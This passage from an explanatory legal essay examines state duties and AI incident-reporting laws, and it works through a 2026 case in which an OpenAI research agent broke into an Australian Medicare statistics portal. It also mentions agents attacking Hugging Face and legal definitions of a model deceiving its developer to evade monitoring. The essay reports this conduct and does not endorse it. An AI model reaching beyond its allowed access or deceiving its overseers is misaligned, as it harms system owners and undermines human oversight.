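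### The climate opinion

In its most important recent statement on these duties, a unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the ICJ found that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. Customary law arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, so a state cannot escape the duty by leaving the climate treaties.

The court described the standard of due diligence as stringent. A state has to seek out scientific information, assess risks, cooperate with other states and regulate private companies. How much it must do depends partly on its means, so the court used the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

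A state that breaches the duty must stop the breach and may have to make full reparation. The claimant must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the damage, which is hard when almost every country emits greenhouse gases. But the court did not accept that having many contributors makes responsibility impossible to establish, and each state can be held responsible for its own breach.

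The law can workably combine capacity and responsibility in this way. A state's capacity affects how much it must do to prevent harm, while its own wrongdoing determines whether it owes repair. Corvia could apply the same reasoning to Brill's home state if that state had failed to supervise the company. It would have a much weaker claim against Arden's home state, which did nothing to cause the blackout.

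The opinion is not binding, though states and courts will find it hard to ignore. The greater difficulty is applying it to AI. The court could draw on decades of environmental treaties and on scientific assessments that governments had approved. AI has no comparable body of treaties, and experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

### Must states already regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this disagreement does not excuse governments from acting. They start from the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration expresses as a rule about environmental damage. Where a threat is serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

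1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction, though scientists disagree about whether the threat is real.
2. The precautionary principle applies to such threats as part of general international law.
3. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, including uncertain ones.
4. Therefore states already have a legal duty to regulate the development of AI.

The second step extends existing law. Druzin and colleagues support it with treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and a trade agreement on food safety, all of which reach beyond the environment. They also cite evidence against it. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that the precautionary principle applies only to the environment in general international law. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle.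 A tribunal on the law of the sea was more favourable in 2011, but only noted a "trend" towards making precaution customary law.

Druzin and colleagues also need the precautionary principle to *require* regulation, not just permit it. Under the Rio wording, uncertainty is a bad reason for governments to delay, but the wording doesn't specify what they should do instead. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that precaution can forbid every option, because regulating has risks too. For example, a halt to AI research might delay a treatment that would save many lives.

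The third step raises the question of whose lives a state must protect. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or control, but an AI catastrophe could begin in one country and kill people everywhere. In 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee helped close this gap by interpreting the right to life to mean that states should regulate companies whose activities at home have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. Its interpretations carry weight but do not bind states as a treaty does, and it is debatable whether extinction by a future system is "reasonably foreseeable".

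A more modest argument would be stronger. After AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, no government with a frontier developer could say that such intrusions were unforeseeable. If due diligence covers software, it would plausibly require these governments to make developers monitor their agents and report what goes wrong. This argument does not depend on a risk of extinction or on a new role for the precautionary principle, but it supports much less than a general duty to regulate AI.

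Neither argument shows that a capable state must send engineers to Corvia. Both concern what a state must do about activities under its own control, so they leave open whether it must also help when the danger comes from somewhere else.

### Notification and assistance after a nuclear accident

States have dealt with that question for nuclear power. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radiation. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties at the IAEA, one on early notification and the other on assistance.

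| | Notification convention | Assistance convention |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An accident whose radiation may cross a border and endanger another state | A request for help |
| What states must do | Tell states at risk and the IAEA at once what happened, where and when, then send further details | Decide promptly whether they can help, and tell the state that asked |
| What states may choose | Whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons | Whether to ask for help, and whether to give it |
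| Who leads | The state with the accident provides the information | The state receiving help directs the work on its territory |

The notification convention calls for a first report before anyone has a full explanation, and it requires governments to keep a contact point that others can reach. Its weak point is that the duty to report depends on a government judging that radiation might matter to another state. Ministers who hope to contain an accident quietly may persuade themselves that it won't.

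The assistance convention addresses several problems that would otherwise deter Arden from sending help. Governments tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could offer. The receiving state keeps overall control of the assistance. Helpers may work free or ask for reimbursement, and the receiving state normally takes over legal claims for damage they cause, though governments may opt out of this provision. An AI treaty could copy all of these terms. Corvia would then know whom to ask for help, and Arden would know that an honest mistake would not lead to a ruinous lawsuit.

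It would still leave every capable state free to refuse. In Corvia, a prompt refusal would help more than silence, because the ministers could ask someone else, but if ten states refused promptly, the copies would keep spreading. The International Law Commission's 2016 draft articles on disasters would also let other states refuse, requiring them only to consider a request and reply. The stricken state would have to seek outside help when a disaster clearly exceeds its capacity, and could not refuse help arbitrarily. In 2024, the UN General Assembly decided to turn these articles into a treaty by the end of 2027.

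The law of the sea is more demanding. States must require the captain of any ship flying their flag to help people in danger of being lost at sea, as far as the captain can without seriously endangering the ship, its crew or passengers. Under a 1979 convention, coastal states also divide the oceans into regions and name the state responsible for coordinating rescues in each. Corvia needs assigned duties like these. They apply to private captains as well as governments, and a captain must help even if someone else caused the emergency.

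Saving sailors is usually cheaper than rescuing a country's power supply, and the nearest ship is easier to identify than the best AI team. These differences justify a ceiling on cost and a list of capable teams, but they don't rule out a legal duty for AI developers to assist.

### What AI developers have to report

The new AI laws deal mostly with prevention and notification. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) see China, the EU and American states beginning to converge, particularly in asking developers to plan ahead for dangerous capabilities. The triggers and deadlines for reporting incidents still differ widely.

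| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Voluntary, July 2025 |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | |
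| | A death | 10 days | |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | January 2026 |
| | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident covered by the law | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| China's emergency guidelines for generative AI | Incidents in ten categories, graded by severity | Guidance rather than a binding deadline | September 2025 |

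Developers must comply with the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign its voluntary code. They can show that they comply by following the code, but those that refuse to sign must show it in another way. As Zhang and colleagues note, a report under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to send one. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which makes the EU law more useful in an emergency than one that only requires reports.

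California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report a narrow set of events, which it calls critical safety incidents. These include loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights, if either kills or injures someone. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to a suitable public safety authority when lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine for a large developer is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600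 million.

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its three-day reporting deadline is much shorter than California's ordinary deadline. The New York law was not yet in force in December 2026.

China treats AI more explicitly as a possible source of emergencies. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and its guidelines for generative AI cover preparation, monitoring, rescue and recovery. But the guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophe. The strictest Chinese deadlines are in separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025. These give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident on their networks, and most other operators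 four hours. The rules apply to whoever runs the damaged network, who may not know that another company's AI caused the damage.

Two days is a long time at the rate Brill's system spreads. There would be 256 times as many copies after two days and about 4,100 times as many after three. The legal deadlines also set only the latest time for telling a regulator. None of these laws requires a developer to warn a foreign government, and California's law authorises officials to pass reports to other parts of the American government but does not mention foreign governments. Brill could therefore meet its deadline and Corvia could still learn of the danger only when its power stations began to fail.

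Many countries would have no incident report to pass on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier AI risks, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found especially clear gaps in emergency response and in sharing information across borders.

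### The Medicare incident

An intrusion in Australia shows how these laws work in practice. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

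| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check |
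| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have now heard |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach on its own.

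The delay kept the owner of a government server unaware of a vulnerability that OpenAI knew about. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, quotes Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as estimating that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about ten hours. If that is roughly right, four weeks was far too long to wait for a complete explanation.

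#### Did any law require earlier notice?

Australian law does not seem to require AI companies to report incidents such as breaches of government systems. The Saudi newspaper Okaz's report *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي* says that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents.

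California's law was in force, and OpenAI is based there. If the breach had been a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August. But it probably wasn't one, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published accounts don't show the agent deceiving OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. New York's deadline would have been 15 August, but its law had not taken effect.

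The EU code is the most likely to have required a report, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI had signed it. If its five-day deadline ran from 12 August, the report would have been due on 17 August. However, it is unclear whether reading non-public statistics is serious enough, or whether the duty covers an unreleased model that broke into a computer outside the EU. In any case, the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office. A company could have obeyed all of these laws without informing the Australian government.

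International law would not have helped much either. Under the reasoning in the Albanian case, the United States might owe Australia a warning if the US government knew of a serious danger. But no public evidence shows that American officials knew before September, and an intrusion that took some statistics is probably not the kind of significant harm the rule covers.

The intrusion may have been unlawful even though OpenAI had no clear legal duty to notify Australia. Head Topics states that the agent broke no current law, but it also reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hacking laws usually require a person who knows or intends that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not intend it, and an AI agent is not a legal person. The Australian government is therefore considering a "failure to prevent"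 offence, which would apply to a company that took too little care.

#### What a reporting law would have changed

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. One was that it should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That wording is more tentative than the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), which presents mandatory reporting as settled. The government did not publish the review's findings. It plans a new regulator and AI safety legislation in 2027, so Australian developers and their foreign rivals still had no such reporting duty at the end of 2026. OpenAI told the October hearing that it would support one.

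The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion 92 days after it happened. A five-day deadline starting on 12 August would have shortened that delay by only 24 days. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done, and another nine passed after OpenAI's email arrived. To avoid those delays as well, the law would have to make developers monitor their agents, and governments would need an email address that someone checks at night.

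The Australian plans are expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. This is sensible because a deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched old records after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it has since notified more than 100 organisations about such incidents. Punishing every discovery equally harshly would make other companies less willing to search. The protection should not cover a failure to monitor, because companies would then face no penalty for carelessness.

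### Channels and promises between governments

The United States and China have begun to build something like the notification part of the nuclear system. After their presidents met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced regular talks on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ mainly in that the White House now calls the technology "super intelligence".

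In a November speech, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the purpose of the AI dialogue with China was to let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally entered a Chinese power network, Chinese officials might well take it for an attack, and a quick call could tell them what had happened and how to stop it.

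It is less clear when either country would have to use the channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end. These questions matter because, as the Medicare email shows, a warning achieves little when it reaches the wrong inbox. Bessent still described the channel as one the two countries were establishing.

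When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Bessent later said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

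Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Associated Press reported that it was voluntary and covered companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those measures might prevent an accident or reveal one sooner. Trump also said that he would name someone to oversee the accord, but overseeing promises about company management is different from directing a rescue.

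The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes far more countries. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. It gives governments, companies and researchers a place to discuss AI governance, and its chairs produce a summary. It cannot order a state or company to do anything.

As publicly described, none of the three assigns a duty to assist or names who would lead a response. The US-China channel might bring a faster warning to Washington or Beijing, but Corvia is not part of it. Corvia's ministers could ask either government to share what it learned and to send a team, and either could lawfully decline.
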